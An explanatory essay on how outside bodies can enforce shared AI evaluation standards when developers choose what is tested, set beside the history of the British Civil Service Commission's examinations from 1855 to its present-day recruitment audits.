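# Outside enforcement of shared AI evaluation standards when developers choose what is tested

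## What an examining body controls, and what it leaves to others

In an AI evaluation, researchers give an artificial intelligence system questions, tasks or scenarios and analyse how it responds. Some evaluations measure what the system can do, such as break into a computer network or give useful advice on growing a virus, while others look for unwanted behaviour such as lying. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and what safeguards to put around it, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (autumn 2026).

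Developers, the companies that build AI models, do much of this testing themselves. In a keynote reported by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, Rumman Chowdhury of the organisation Humane Intelligence said that in standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Developers also bring in third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test their models or check their safety claims. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model's safety that can be tested against evidence, such as that the model gives no meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon. Developers can combine such claims into a safety case, a structured argument that they are adequately managing the risks of an activity.

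Developers typically have a large say in which risks and systems an outside body tests, and the outside body then vouches for the result. This is still true after a year of promises about independent scrutiny. In October 2026, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public, even as Anthropic prepares to admit embedded assessors (third-party evaluators who work inside a developer with access to non-public systems). The British Civil Service Commission worked under the same arrangement from 1855, examining and certifying recruits in subjects that government departments largely chose. In both cases, it is unclear whether an outside body can hold all organisations to one standard when each decides what its own examination covers, or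 what powers the body would need to do so.

### The powers inside "independent testing"

The phrase "independent testing" runs together at least seven powers, and different parties can hold them:

- choosing the test content, meaning the subjects, risks, tasks and systems that a test covers;
- fixing the test conditions, meaning how the test runs: time, number of attempts, tools, supporting software and scoring rule;
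- setting the pass standard, the result that counts as good enough;
- administration, which is running the test, marking it and recording the result;
- issuing the certificate, the outside body's formal statement that the organisation met the standard;
- publishing, or deciding how much of the result other people learn;
- imposing a penalty on an organisation that fails or refuses the test.

Content and conditions are easy to confuse, partly because the same person often writes both down in one document. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses the single term "evaluation protocol" in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for the choice of test items, the wording of prompts, the way evaluators query the model and the scoring of its answers. Two evaluators can use identical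 tasks and reach different results, because much depends on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps during a test. In an example from OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a model finishes a long task in a harness that saves its progress and retries failed actions, but never finishes the same task in a simpler one. Choosing a good harness is part of elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do in a test. An evaluator who puts little effort into elicitation will tend to understate what the model can do.

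A developer can also shape test content indirectly, by deciding what to claim. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, distinguish verification, which confirms whether a claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the company behind it. An outsider who only verifies checks the developer's claims, so any risk the developer made no claim about goes unexamined. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to define metrics and criteria themselves rather than validate approaches the company has already selected.

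The pass standard in many AI safety tests works differently from that of a school examination. Success at a dangerous task counts against the model, or at least obliges the developer to add safeguards, so the developer may have a commercial interest in a low score. In September 2026 OpenAI described applying its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability to its model GPT-6 Astra. A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack on such a target from a high-level goal alone. OpenAI wrote that definition and chose the mix of benchmarks and expert assessments used to apply it. To its credit, it did not use this freedom to give itself a favorable result, but nothing in the arrangement would require another company to set the same threshold.

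Running a test, certifying the outcome and publishing it can likewise fall to different parties. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* announced a partnership in early 2025 between the company and the US government's AI Safety Institute. The two were to write tests jointly and Scale was to run them, but the developer could choose whether to share the results with the institute, and so could withhold a bad one. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which Britain's AI Security Institute wrote before taking its present name in February 2025, considered the science too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe.

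Publication terms vary. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts under which outside assessors must get written approval before publishing anything about an unreleased model. OpenAI says that it reviews their work for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depends on the findings. Several assessors have published detailed reports after such a review. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, says it keeps more control over its own work. It decides its methods, controls the analysis and write-up, and lets developers ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable findings.

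Even an evaluator with that much autonomy can lose control of what it tests if it has too little time, without anyone striking topics from its list. NPR reported, based on SecureBio's own disclosure, that the nonprofit agreed to five business days to test Astra before release and received four. Under the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment to fit the time it had.

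The power that outside evaluators most obviously lack is the power to impose penalties. They can report a bad result, sometimes publicly, but under voluntary arrangements the developer decides whether to delay a release. Buyers and insurers can also put pressure on developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the AI companies they buy from, and they expect insurers to want audit results before offering cover. A buyer needs no legal authority over a developer to punish a failure by refusing to buy, but it does need to learn of the failure.

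### Why developers usually hold the content

The plainest reason for developers to choose what is tested is that they know their systems and how they were built. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' own industry body, assigns the main risk assessments to internal teams for this reason and treats outsiders as a complement. These teams first test for dangerous capabilities and then check whether the safeguards work. The Forum has an interest in making this argument, but the argument has some merit. To write an evaluation, someone has to work out how a harm could come about, turn that into tasks a model can attempt, find the prompts and software that draw out its ability, and decide how to judge the answers. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo that compares governments, companies and third parties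 as authors of tests, accept that much of the necessary expertise and data is in the private sector.

Secrecy adds to this advantage. Developers protect unreleased models, training data and the details of their safeguards from competitors and attackers, and the Frontier Model Forum advises giving assessors only the minimum information they need. Secrecy can also keep a system from being tested at all, because a developer may use it internally without ever selling it, and outsiders can hardly ask to test a system they don't know exists.

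Some tests also require more resources than outside examiners have. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose files anyone could download and modify, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Its staff retrained the model to increase its harmful capabilities and measured the result. OpenAI asked outside experts to review this experiment rather than repeat it, reasoning that few organisations beyond the major laboratories have the infrastructure to do so. The reviewers' recommendations changed the final procedure, but OpenAI decided which ones to adopt and published its reasons for rejecting the rest.

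Outside evaluators also have to work quickly. Brundage and colleagues point out that models and the software around them change so often that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Dave Kasten of the research group Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. An evaluator who starts writing tests when the model arrives will probably finish too late. The AI Security Institute dealt with this by designing, reviewing and approving its evaluations before it received the model, so that its staff could run them at once.

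These reasons for leaving content to the developer are strongest for costly experiments on one particular model and for facts about unreleased systems. They are much weaker for the prior decision about which risks deserve a test. Thurnherr and colleagues observe that outsiders can build some evaluations without access to the model being tested. Their example is a study of whether a model helps people towards a biological weapon using information that is already public, which needs biologists far more than access to the model's inner workings. Where a test needs classified information, secrecy is a reason for a government rather than a company to write it. Outside evaluators also keep some material secret. SecureBio keeps one set of tasks private and compares a model's scores on it with its scores on tasks that others have seen, to check for leaks.

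Tests that companies write for their own products have practical advantages, but they also create a conflict of interest, which Thurnherr and colleagues regard as their chief drawback. The conflict has an effect even if nobody falsifies a mark, as two invented cases with simple arithmetic show.

### Illustration: seven risk areas out of ten

Suppose a model fails in two of ten risk areas and an outside body has time to test seven. There are 120 ways to choose the seven areas, and only eight of them miss both weak areas, because all seven must then come from the eight areas where the model is sound. A random choice therefore has a 1 − 8/120, or about 93%, chance of finding at least one failure. A developer who knows the weak areas can pick one of those eight selections, which reduces the chance to zero. The outside body could then mark every answer correctly and truthfully certify that the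 model passed all seven areas.

A developer whose choice of what to test is unrelated to the weak areas hides them no better than the random draw does. Real choices are unlikely to be so neutral, because a company tends to have good tests for the risks it has studied, which are probably the ones it has worked hardest to reduce. Its selection can therefore favour its strengths without any intent to deceive.

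The outside body also cannot infer the missing results from those it has. The AI Security Institute found that performance varied greatly even between areas of hacking, and concluded that a low score in one was not enough to judge how much a model might help in others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to state what a test leaves out. In this example, such a statement would alert a careful reader to the three untested areas, but would not reveal the failures in two of them.

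Giving the outside body even a small share of the choice makes a large difference. Suppose a system is weak in two of ten areas, and seven areas are tested. If the developer chooses six sound areas and the outside body draws the seventh at random from the remaining four, the test finds a failure half the time. If the developer chooses only five and the outside body draws two, the test finds at least one failure 70% of the time.

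Letting developers choose what is tested is a bigger problem when several of them are supposed to share a standard. If two developers each choose seven areas out of the same ten, they must have at least four in common. If four developers do this, there may be no area in which all of them were tested, although each holds a certificate for seven. Preventing this requires a common minimum, which is a requirement on content or results that applies to every organisation under test.

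### Illustration: one attempt or twenty

The conditions of a test can also change its result, even when the content is fixed. For example, a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of independent attempts, and it passes the test only if it never succeeds during the test. With one permitted attempt, it passes 95% of the time. With twenty, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, so it fails more often than it passes. The model, the task and the pass standard are the same in both tests, and the marking is free of mistakes. Whoever sets the number of attempts therefore largely determines the result. Honest marking cannot correct for that choice, just as it cannot restore a risk area that the developer left off the list.

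The scoring rule matters as much as the number of attempts. If the evaluator reports the average success rate instead of whether the model ever succeeded, extra attempts make the 5% estimate more precise but don't raise the score. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which may not be true in real tests. An average of 5% could come from a model that always solves one task in a set of twenty and never solves the other nineteen, and repeated attempts wouldn't help that model solve more tasks. Most models presumably fall between these extremes, and an evaluator who allows only one attempt per task can't tell where.

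The right number of attempts depends on the person the test is meant to represent. OpenAI suggests that reports consider the expected cost of one success alongside the success rate, since a low rate may still matter if an attacker can afford to keep trying. At a 5% success rate, an attacker needs twenty attempts on average. If each attempt costs ten dollars, a success costs about two hundred dollars, which is little protection against someone who can easily check whether an attempt has worked. But if every failed attempt risks alerting the victim, the attacker may never get twenty attempts.

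## The British Civil Service Commission and departmental examinations, 1855–1870

Until 1855, a young man usually became a clerk in a British government department through patronage, which meant that somebody with influence nominated him. Ministers chose the clerks for the principal offices of state. In the revenue departments, such as Customs and the Inland Revenue, the nominations belonged to the Secretary of the Treasury, as Viscount Goderich explained in an 1857 Commons debate recorded in Hansard. The Secretary shared them out among friendly members of Parliament (MPs), who could use them to oblige their constituents.

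Departments did examine their new clerks, but few failed. *Junior Clerkships in the Civil Service*, published in The Spectator in January 1859, gave two reasons. The examiner was an official of the same office who examined recruits about once a year and did not want to send a frightened boy home. He also worked under the person who had made the appointment. One old chief clerk tested a recruit's arithmetic by asking him how much two and two were, and passed him. Staff at the Inland Revenue told a story about a protégé of Lord Liverpool, a former prime minister, whom they had twice sent back as useless. Liverpool appointed him a third time and hinted that if the office still found him unfit for a clerkship, he would become one of its commissioners. These are office anecdotes, but Edward Romilly, chairman of the Audit Office, gave similar evidence to a parliamentary committee in 1860. According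 to Lord Stanley's summary in Hansard, a clerk who could hardly read or write had once joined the Audit Office, and the office had the greatest difficulty in getting rid of him.

Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan, a senior Treasury official, proposed a remedy in a report they finished in 1853. A central board would examine candidates for the whole service, and most first appointments would be filled by open competition, meaning an examination that any qualified person could enter. William Gladstone, then chancellor of the exchequer, supported them, but most of the cabinet did not. According to PoliticsHome (2024), Trevelyan made matters worse by leaking details to *The Times*, which offended colleagues whose competence the report had criticised.

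The government fell early in 1855 over its conduct of the Crimean War. Lord Palmerston's new government then introduced a smaller reform through an Order in Council, a decree that ministers issue in the monarch's name without a vote in Parliament. Eaton (1880), in *Civil Service in Great Britain*, identified three retreats from the original plan: each department's rules would follow the views of its head, the existing patrons would go on nominating, and the examinations did not have to be competitive. When some MPs pressed for more that July, Palmerston asked the House to be content with examination for the time being. The House set their motion aside by 140 votes to 125, according to a report of the debate reproduced by Dickens Journals Online.

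### The Order of 21 May 1855

The Order appointed Sir Edward Ryan, John George Shaw Lefevre and Romilly as Civil Service Commissioners. All three already held public posts. Under the terms printed in The London Gazette, the government's official newspaper, the monarch could dismiss them at any time, and they needed the Treasury's approval to appoint assistant examiners. Before a young man could start work on probation in a junior post, the Commissioners had to check that he was within the department's age limits, was healthy enough for the job, had a suitable character, and had the knowledge and ability the duties required.

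The Order, as printed in The London Gazette, left the rules on all four points to "the discretion of the Chief Authorities" of each department, whom the Commissioners would assist. The same sentence barred the Commissioners from changing how candidates were nominated or appointed.

In June 1855 the Commissioners wrote to every department to ask what examination it required and whom it had appointed since the Order, according to the chancellor's statement to the Commons that month, recorded in Hansard. Departments replied with their subjects. The department or the Treasury nominated a candidate, the Commissioners examined him, and if he satisfied them they issued a certificate of qualification for that post. Chapman stresses in *Setting Standards Civil Service* that the certificate went to the department and not to the candidate. The new clerk then served six months' probation, during which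 the head of the department set whatever tests he liked and decided whether to keep him. The Commissioners had no say over probation or pay. A department head could also avoid the certificate when he appointed a person of mature age with special qualifications from another career to a post without an age limit, if he recorded his reason.

The Commissioners therefore controlled the running of the examinations and the issuing of certificates, while the departments controlled the content. Who controlled the pass standard is less clear. The Order did not separate the standard from the subjects, so the departments had a claim to it, but the Commissioners marked the papers and had to decide whether each candidate knew enough.

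Chapman argues that the Commissioners' power depended essentially on the requirement for the certificate. The requirement gave them a veto, which no outside evaluator of AI models has under today's voluntary arrangements. Some clerks who had already satisfied their own department's examiner had to sit again before the Commissioners, because the Order made no exception for them. Eaton reports that one of Palmerston's nominees failed in the first year. When the prime minister sent for the papers, the Commission replied that he could inspect them at its office, like anybody else. Eaton admired the Commission and may have told the most flattering version of the story. He also records that in 1859 Parliament refused civil service pensions to people whom the Commission had not examined, which gave clerks themselves a reason to get the certificate.

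### What the departments asked for

By 1859 the departments had made very different use of their freedom to choose subjects, as The Spectator found when it compared their requirements.

| Department | Subjects for a junior clerkship |
|---|---|
| Post Office | Handwriting, spelling and three rules of arithmetic |
| Customs | The same, plus vulgar and decimal fractions, English composition, geography and English history |
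| Inland Revenue | As for Customs, but with history in general instead of English history |
| Foreign Office | A long list of much harder subjects |

The Post Office's three rules were reduction (converting between units, such as pounds and pence), the rule of three (finding the fourth number in a proportion) and practice (a quick method of pricing quantities). The Colonial Office and the Treasury had long lists like the Foreign Office's. But the Post Office, Customs and the Inland Revenue together employed more than two-thirds of civil servants, so most recruits faced one of the easier examinations.

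Test conditions varied much less than content. Candidates sat at separate desks and answered printed papers with stated time limits, while a clerk watched for cheating. There was no oral examination. Candidates had plenty of time, for example two hours to write a little over two folio pages on the life of the Duke of Wellington or the events of the year. In competitions for the larger departments, arithmetic generally carried up to 350 marks, against 150 for geography or history, so that a boy good at office work would not lose to one who had merely read more.

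The same board therefore issued certificates that represented very different amounts of knowledge. This did little harm to the departments, since each had chosen its own subjects and the certificate named the post. But anyone who took a Post Office certificate and a Foreign Office certificate as evidence of the same ability would have been wrong. The three large departments had a common minimum in practice, because all of them tested handwriting, spelling and basic arithmetic, but the Order did not require this.

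### How many candidates failed

A select committee of the Commons, chaired by Lord Stanley, reviewed the system in 1860. The Spectator covered its report twice in the issue of 18 August, giving the number of nominations up to the end of 1859 as 10,860 in the news summary and 10,660 in the leading article. One of these figures is presumably a misprint. Both articles put the failures at 2,479, which is about 23% of either total.

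A more serious problem is the news summary's claim that failures were most frequent in 1855–56, when more than half of 1,686 candidates failed. The Commissioners' own annual reports suggest a much lower rate. In the first, which Eaton cites, they had examined 1,078 people and found 309 of them not competent, or 29%. According to Hansard, Goderich read figures to the Commons showing that by February 1857 they had granted 1,906 certificates and refused 956, a refusal rate of 33%. More than half of 1,686 means at least 844 failures. If the 1,686 included the first 1,078, then at least 535 of the next 608 candidates failed, or 88%, which is hard to believe. The 956 refusals are just over half of the 1,906 certificates, so somebody may have compared failures with passes instead of with all candidates, but that is a guess and does not explain where 1,686 came from. A failure rate of about a third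 is the safer figure for the early period.

Both accounts give the same reasons for candidates' failure. All but 106 of the 2,479 fell short in spelling or arithmetic. In a separate count in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers, all but 183 of the 2,331 candidates rejected since 1856 had failed in spelling, handwriting or arithmetic. The committee thought that people who accused the examiners of asking for too much education should bear this in mind. That is a fair reply, although the figures partly reflect what the departments chose to test. The Post Office, for example, tested candidates on almost nothing besides these subjects.

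The Commissioners blamed patronage for the poor quality of candidates. They observed, in an extract in Hansard's *Admissions to the Civil Service*, that people who recommended a candidate often wanted to provide for a friend, not to supply the public with a useful officer. The Spectator partly blamed middle-class schools, and added that families sent their clever sons into business or the professions and the dull ones into the civil service. An experiment in the Commission's own office supports the Commissioners. The Commission had four clerkships to fill and told a few heads of colleges and schools, and some other interested people, about the vacancies. Of the 44 candidates who sat the examination, at least 25 had been to a university, and the four winners earned about 70% of the marks on papers that included classics and mathematics. The salaries were attractive, and the Commission had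 some influence over who heard of the vacancies, so the candidates were not a fair sample of the public. But the experiment shows that better candidates existed and that the usual patrons were not finding them.

Failures became less common after the first years. Subtracting the early figures from the totals for 1859 gives a failure rate of roughly a fifth between February 1857 and the end of 1859. This is only approximate, since the later totals count nominations and not everyone nominated sat the examination. The Spectator reported that the Commissioners attributed the fall mainly to a lower standard of examination, an admission that examiners have little reason to invent.

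Politicians who disagreed about open competition agreed that a pass standard tends to fall. Lord Stanley, who favoured open competition, said that "a mere pass test can never be kept up" (Hansard). He argued that candidates have a strong interest in getting in and only the public interest weighs against them, so there is always an inclination to make admission easier. Palmerston, who opposed open competition, also said in a February 1860 debate that a standard examination tended to "sink down to a minimum" (Hansard).

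None of them described a particular occasion on which a department or an examiner lowered the standard, and there is some evidence that the Commissioners resisted pressure to do so. Alexander Baillie Cochrane, the Commission's most persistent critic in the Commons, complained in 1863 that they had repeatedly refused department heads' requests to relax their regulations. Eaton also says that they withstood great pressure to pass individual favourites. But a board can refuse every request for a favour and still let its general standard slip, particularly if a third of nominees are failing and departments want their vacancies filled.

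### Limited competition

Frequent examination failures inconvenienced patrons. William Hayter, Secretary of the Treasury under Palmerston, kept having to find new nominees for the same vacancy, and his political friends disliked having their protégés rejected. The Spectator traces limited competition, an examination open only to candidates nominated for the vacancy, to this difficulty. Usually three people competed for one post. The best of them got it if he met the pass standard. If he didn't, the patron nominated three more.

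Goderich told the Commons in June 1857 that the Colonial Office had already adopted competition for clerkships, but that neither Customs nor the Inland Revenue had held any such competition. This does not fit the Spectator's account, in which the practice started in Customs, the Inland Revenue and the Post Office and spread to the smaller offices. Another MP said in the same debate, recorded in Hansard, that only two of the 210 Customs vacancies in 1856 had been opened to competition of any kind. Two people competed for them, and one failed.

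Patrons came to like the arrangement. Hayter now had three favours to give for each vacancy instead of one, and his Conservative successor, William Jolliffe, sometimes nominated four people. But the number of competitors was a poor guide to how hard it was to win, because the patron also chose the rivals. Richard Monckton Milnes, an MP who doubted the value of competitive examinations, pointed out in Hansard that a candidate with two feeble opponents could win easily.

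A candidate could face no qualified rival even without bad faith. According to figures Gladstone gave in Hansard, 376 of the 864 people who competed in 1862, or about 44%, were below the pass standard. If patrons had drawn rivals at random from all 864, a candidate with two rivals would have had no qualified opponent about 19% of the time, and a candidate with four rivals less than 4% of the time. But a patron who wanted a particular man to win could pick unqualified rivals every time, however many he had to name.

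The 1860 committee reached much the same conclusion, although Hayter and Jolliffe were both members. John Hennessy, the MP who had proposed the inquiry, summarised its findings for the Commons in 1861 (Hansard). The committee called the existing system a delusion on the public and a fertile source of abuse. A minister could in effect still appoint whom he pleased, while feeling less responsible for the result because the candidate had apparently won a competition. The committee proposed either open competition or a preliminary test that candidates had to pass before they could compete. It preferred open competition in principle but would not advise adopting it at once.

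The government chose the milder remedy. In early 1861 the Treasury introduced a preliminary test and raised the number of competitors to five for a single vacancy, or three per vacancy when there were several. The War Office later adopted a similar plan. Patrons could no longer use rivals who could not spell, so the winner had to beat people who could at least do the job. But patrons could still choose rivals who would only just pass the test, and people without a patron still could not enter.

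Competition also spread slowly. Hennessy told the Commons in 1863 that nominations without any competition had risen from 228 in 1861 to 396 in 1862, and that the share of examinees in limited competitions had fallen from 53% to 42%. Gladstone answered that the number of posts filled by competition had grown from 192 in 1858 to 262 in 1862. Both sets of figures can be right because the service was making more appointments of each kind.

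According to the committee, entirely open competition had been tested in practice only once. In December 1858 Lord Stanley, then the minister for India, announced an open competition for eight writers in his office. The Spectator described the job as mostly copying, at £80 a year to start. By the time of the examination in 1859 there were nine places, and 391 people competed for them, about 43 for each. If the year's total of 1,179 competitors for 259 posts includes this competition, the other 250 posts attracted just over three candidates each, about what limited competition would produce. Palmerston saw such numbers as an argument against opening the service further. According to Hansard, he said that ten vacancies would draw 300 candidates instead of 30, and that nearly all of them would be disappointed after turning their minds away from other careers.

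### The departments' complaint about better-educated clerks

Several department heads told the committee that examinations had brought in clerks who thought themselves too good for the work. Customs and the Post Office complained of young men who argued and who did their own reading and writing in office hours. Sir Thomas Fremantle, chairman of the Board of Customs, had asked his senior staff for their opinions, and Hansard records Cochrane quoting the replies in the Commons. By Cochrane's count, all but one of the 25 were unfavourable. One supervisor had met "a self-sufficiency and presumption" in clerks who were proud of having passed. Others found the new men better educated but less useful, or no more energetic than those who had joined in the six years before 1855.

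These complaints rested on a reasonable argument. For a job that consists of copying letters, an examination in history may select people who will find the work boring. Departments knew their own work, which was a good reason to let them choose the subjects.

The argument is stronger than the evidence for it, which consists of supervisors' impressions. Some of these supervisors valued the old system for other reasons. Fremantle, for example, had often obtained clerkships for the sons of deserving Customs officers. Other witnesses disagreed with him. Romilly at the Audit Office and Herman Merivale at the Colonial Office saw a clear improvement, while John Tilley of the Post Office thought the new system had made little difference. Hard papers are also a poor explanation for discontent at the Post Office, which in 1859 tested only handwriting, spelling and simple arithmetic. George Arbuthnot,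 a Treasury official, had reported discontent among one class of clerks, but when the committee asked him whether competition was to blame, he answered "Certainly not". He thought the salaries were too high for such simple work and had tempted abler men to apply. Even Milnes, who shared many of the departments' doubts, accepted that the examinations had kept out very inefficient people.

Part of the disagreement came from using one examination for two purposes. Simple papers were enough for a pass test, which only had to show that a candidate could do the work, but in a competition they would leave many candidates tied. Gladstone gave this as the reason for the wide choice of general questions. Cochrane liked to read these out for laughs, including one that invited boys in the Admiralty's dockyards to describe the horse, the deer or the bee. Palmerston added that harder questions helped to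 find clerks who could later rise to more demanding posts. A department that wanted only reliable copyists had little need for such clerks and might sensibly prefer an easier paper.

### The Order of 4 June 1870

In 1870 Gladstone's government replaced the 1855 rules with a new Order. Under Clause IV, as reprinted in Papers Past's *Competitive Examination for the Civil Service*, the Commissioners and the head of each department settled that department's rules together, subject to the Treasury's approval. A department could no longer choose its exam subjects alone, and the Commission could not impose them. Because both needed the Treasury's approval, the Treasury was well placed to break a deadlock.

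Clause V introduced open competition from 31 August for the departments listed in Schedule A. The Commissioners wrote the regulations, again with Treasury approval, and could hold one examination for a group of posts in different departments. Under the first regulations, published in The London Gazette, successful candidates chose among the vacancies in order of their marks. Each still had to meet any special rules for the post he chose, so departmental requirements remained alongside the shared examination.

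The Commissioners had to report a candidate qualified before he started work, but they now issued his certificate only after his six months' probation, once the head of the department had sent them a satisfactory record of it. The certificate therefore covered his work during probation as well as his performance in the examination.

Schedule A named more than forty offices, including the Treasury, the War Office, the Admiralty, Customs and the Inland Revenue. The list in Star (Christchurch)'s *Schedule A* includes only the Secretary's department clerks from the Post Office, and omits the Home Office and the Foreign Office. One MP asked why clerks in those two offices should be left out when those at the Treasury, the Colonial Office and the Admiralty were not. Gladstone replied, in Hansard's *Civil Service Competitive Examinations*, that the Foreign Office's duties were peculiar and much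 of the Home Office's work was highly confidential. He did not say why the other three were different. The chancellor, Robert Lowe, explained more directly in Hansard the following month that the government had consulted every head of department, that the heads of these two had preferred to stay out, and that it seemed wiser to proceed by consent than to force the system on them. Their clerks still had to satisfy the Commissioners, because the rule on examination applied whether or not a post was open to competition.

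The Order also allowed exceptions for departments that had joined. Under Clause VII, the Commissioners could waive the examination if the department and the Treasury thought that a post needed professional skills, or that a waiver was in the public interest. Clause VIII let a department head take posts off the list if the Treasury agreed and he published a notice in the *Gazette*. Sinclair Aytoun, a supporter of open competition, told the Commons that these clauses could undo the whole reform. He overstated the danger of Clause VII, since the Commissioners could refuse a waiver, but they had no say under Clause VIII. Lowe answered that some posts might prove unsuitable for competition, and that if the public came to approve of the system, nobody could use the clause to reverse it.

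## British examinations after 1870: common papers, delegated recruitment and polytechnic degrees

In the fifty years after the 1870 Order, shared examination papers for whole grades of staff replaced most departmental lists of subjects. In 1876, after an inquiry led by the MP Lyon Playfair, the government created a Lower Division of clerks, who did routine work on the same terms in every department and entered through the same examination. From the 1890s a single, much harder examination filled senior clerkships at home and posts in the Indian Civil Service.

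An Order of 1920 strengthened the Commissioners further. According to The National Archives' *Records of the Civil Service Commission*, it required them to certify everyone proposed for an established post (a permanent one, normally with a pension) in any department. They could also make regulations on entry to the service, with the Treasury's approval.

A certificate now meant that its holder had passed the same papers as other recruits to the grade, whichever department he joined. Shared competitions also eased the pressure that had lowered the pass standard before 1870. If an examiner ranks 300 candidates for 50 places, the fiftieth candidate sets the effective standard, and marking everyone more leniently admits no one else. This protection depends on having many more candidates than places. With 55 applicants for 50 places, the examiner must again decide how weak a clerk the service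 can accept.

### What departments lost

Departments gave up the choice of examination subjects and, with it, much of their say over who joined them. Assistant inspectors of taxes, however, sat a competition with its own papers, and departments still helped set the rules for posts outside the open scheme, many of which were temporary or minor. For other posts, departments had to take people who had done well in a general examination and teach them the work.

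By 1907, the examination for senior posts increasingly followed the way Oxford and Cambridge taught classics, history, mathematics and natural sciences (Willis, 2019). Candidates from those universities had therefore spent years preparing for it. Everyone sat the same papers, but the papers probably measured an expensive education better than they measured what a department needed.

In the 1960s a committee under John Fulton reviewed the civil service for the prime minister, Harold Wilson. It approved of competition but wanted more weight on social studies and mathematics and less on classics. According to Willis, the main weakness it found was slow results, which let other employers hire some of the candidates first. Departments could not avoid this while a central body did their recruiting.

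### Recruitment returns to departments

The Commissioners still held their veto in 1978. Charles Morris, answering for the government, confirmed that they had to certify everyone proposed for a permanent appointment in the home and diplomatic services, except for direct Crown appointments and posts exempted by statute (Hansard, 1978).

In 1991 the government split the Commission in two. A new Recruitment and Assessment Services Agency took over recruiting and charged departments that chose to use it. Departments and executive agencies could now recruit their own staff below Grade 7, a fairly senior management grade, except for entrants to the fast stream for promising graduates. A small Office of the Civil Service Commissioners stayed on to advise the minister who wrote the recruitment rules and to monitor how departments applied them. For most posts, this monitoring after the fact replaced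 the check on each recruit before appointment.

The present Civil Service Commission has a firmer legal basis. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to appoint on merit after fair and open competition. Under the Act, the Commission, rather than a minister, must publish the Recruitment Principles, which interpret that requirement and bind every department.

The Principles set a common minimum for procedure. A department decides what a job needs, writes the advertisement, chooses the tests and judges the candidates, but it must keep to what it advertised. Common serious breaches in the year to March 2025 included failing to assess candidates on the advertised criteria and using criteria that put outsiders at a disadvantage (Civil Service Commission, 2025). An applicant can thus expect similar treatment across the service, but two people who win posts at the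 same grade may have shown quite different abilities.

The Commission keeps direct control over two kinds of appointment. Its Commissioners chair the competitions for most externally advertised director posts and for all posts above that level, joining at the planning stage and writing the final report. They chaired 166 competitions in 2024–25. Departments also need the Commission's approval for some appointments without open competition, such as those at director level or for more than two years. It considered 461 requests that year, approving 421 as submitted and 32 in part, and refusing eight. The low refusal rate could mean that departments ask only when they have a good case, or that the Commission is easy to persuade.

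### Audits and breaches

In 2024–25 the Commission audited every organisation in its remit. For each of 39 full audits it picked six recruitment campaigns and six appointments made without open competition, asked for all the evidence and met the department to discuss it. A panel that included the First Civil Service Commissioner then agreed the rating. Another 28 organisations had an interim audit, which covered two campaigns and two such appointments and gave no rating. *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends*, by the chief executive (Owen, 2025), gives the total as 71 audits, four more than the sum of these figures.

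Departments design the recruitment, but the Commission chooses which campaigns to inspect, so a department cannot put forward only its best ones. The sample is small, at six or two campaigns per organisation. The Commission inspected about 290 campaigns in total, in a year when more than 56,000 people joined through open competition.

Of the 39 organisations with a full audit, the Commission rated 13 "good", 20 "fair" and six "needs improvement". It gave none the lowest rating, "requires regulatory intervention". The six that needed improvement included the Cabinet Office, the Commission's own sponsor department, which is some evidence that the Commission is not lenient towards those it depends on. Counting organisations can hide how much recruitment the poorly rated ones handle. *Civil Service Commission flags concerns over HR capability* (Brecknell, 2017) reported that when the Commission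 used an older colour-coded scale in 2017, it rated only eight organisations red, but 58% of recruitment went through those rated red or amber-red.

The number of breaches more than tripled in 2024–25, although departments recruited far fewer people. The figures below come from that year's report, the Civil Service Commission (2024) report and the one the Commission published a year earlier. The last column is simple division.

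| Year to March | People appointed | Breaches | Breaches per 1,000 appointments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98,815 | 176 | 1.8 |
| 2023 | 90,251 | 82 | 0.9 |
| 2024 | 98,328 | 71 | 0.7 |
| 2025 | 60,544 | 234 | 3.9 |

The Commission attributes the jump to its audits, which found breaches that departments had not reported. If that is right, the low counts of the two previous years mostly reflect how little checking was done. They are poor evidence that recruitment was sound then, or that it got worse when the count rose to 234. The Commission classed 99 of the 234 breaches as serious, meaning that they materially affected fairness, openness or merit, and 135 as technical.

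### What the Commission can do about a breach

The Civil Service Commission (2026) calls itself "an educating regulator" in a notice about its training workshops, and its responses to breaches fit the description. Technical breaches count towards the audit rating and may lead to extra training if there are many. After a serious breach, the chief executive may write to the department's director of human resources. A fundamental breach, meaning egregious or wilful non-compliance, triggers an immediate audit and a letter from the First Commissioner to the department's most senior official. The published responses do not include fines or the cancellation of appointments.

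The Civil Service Commission recorded no fundamental breach in 2024–25, but it found one at the Home Office in June 2026. Special advisers, ministers' political appointees, had taken part in a recruitment campaign, although the law bars them from every stage of recruitment. According to the Commission's *Breach of the Recruitment Principles* (2026), the First Commissioner wrote to the head of the Home Office, and then to the heads of all departments to remind them of the rule. The Home Office had received a "fair" rating in the 2024–25 audits.

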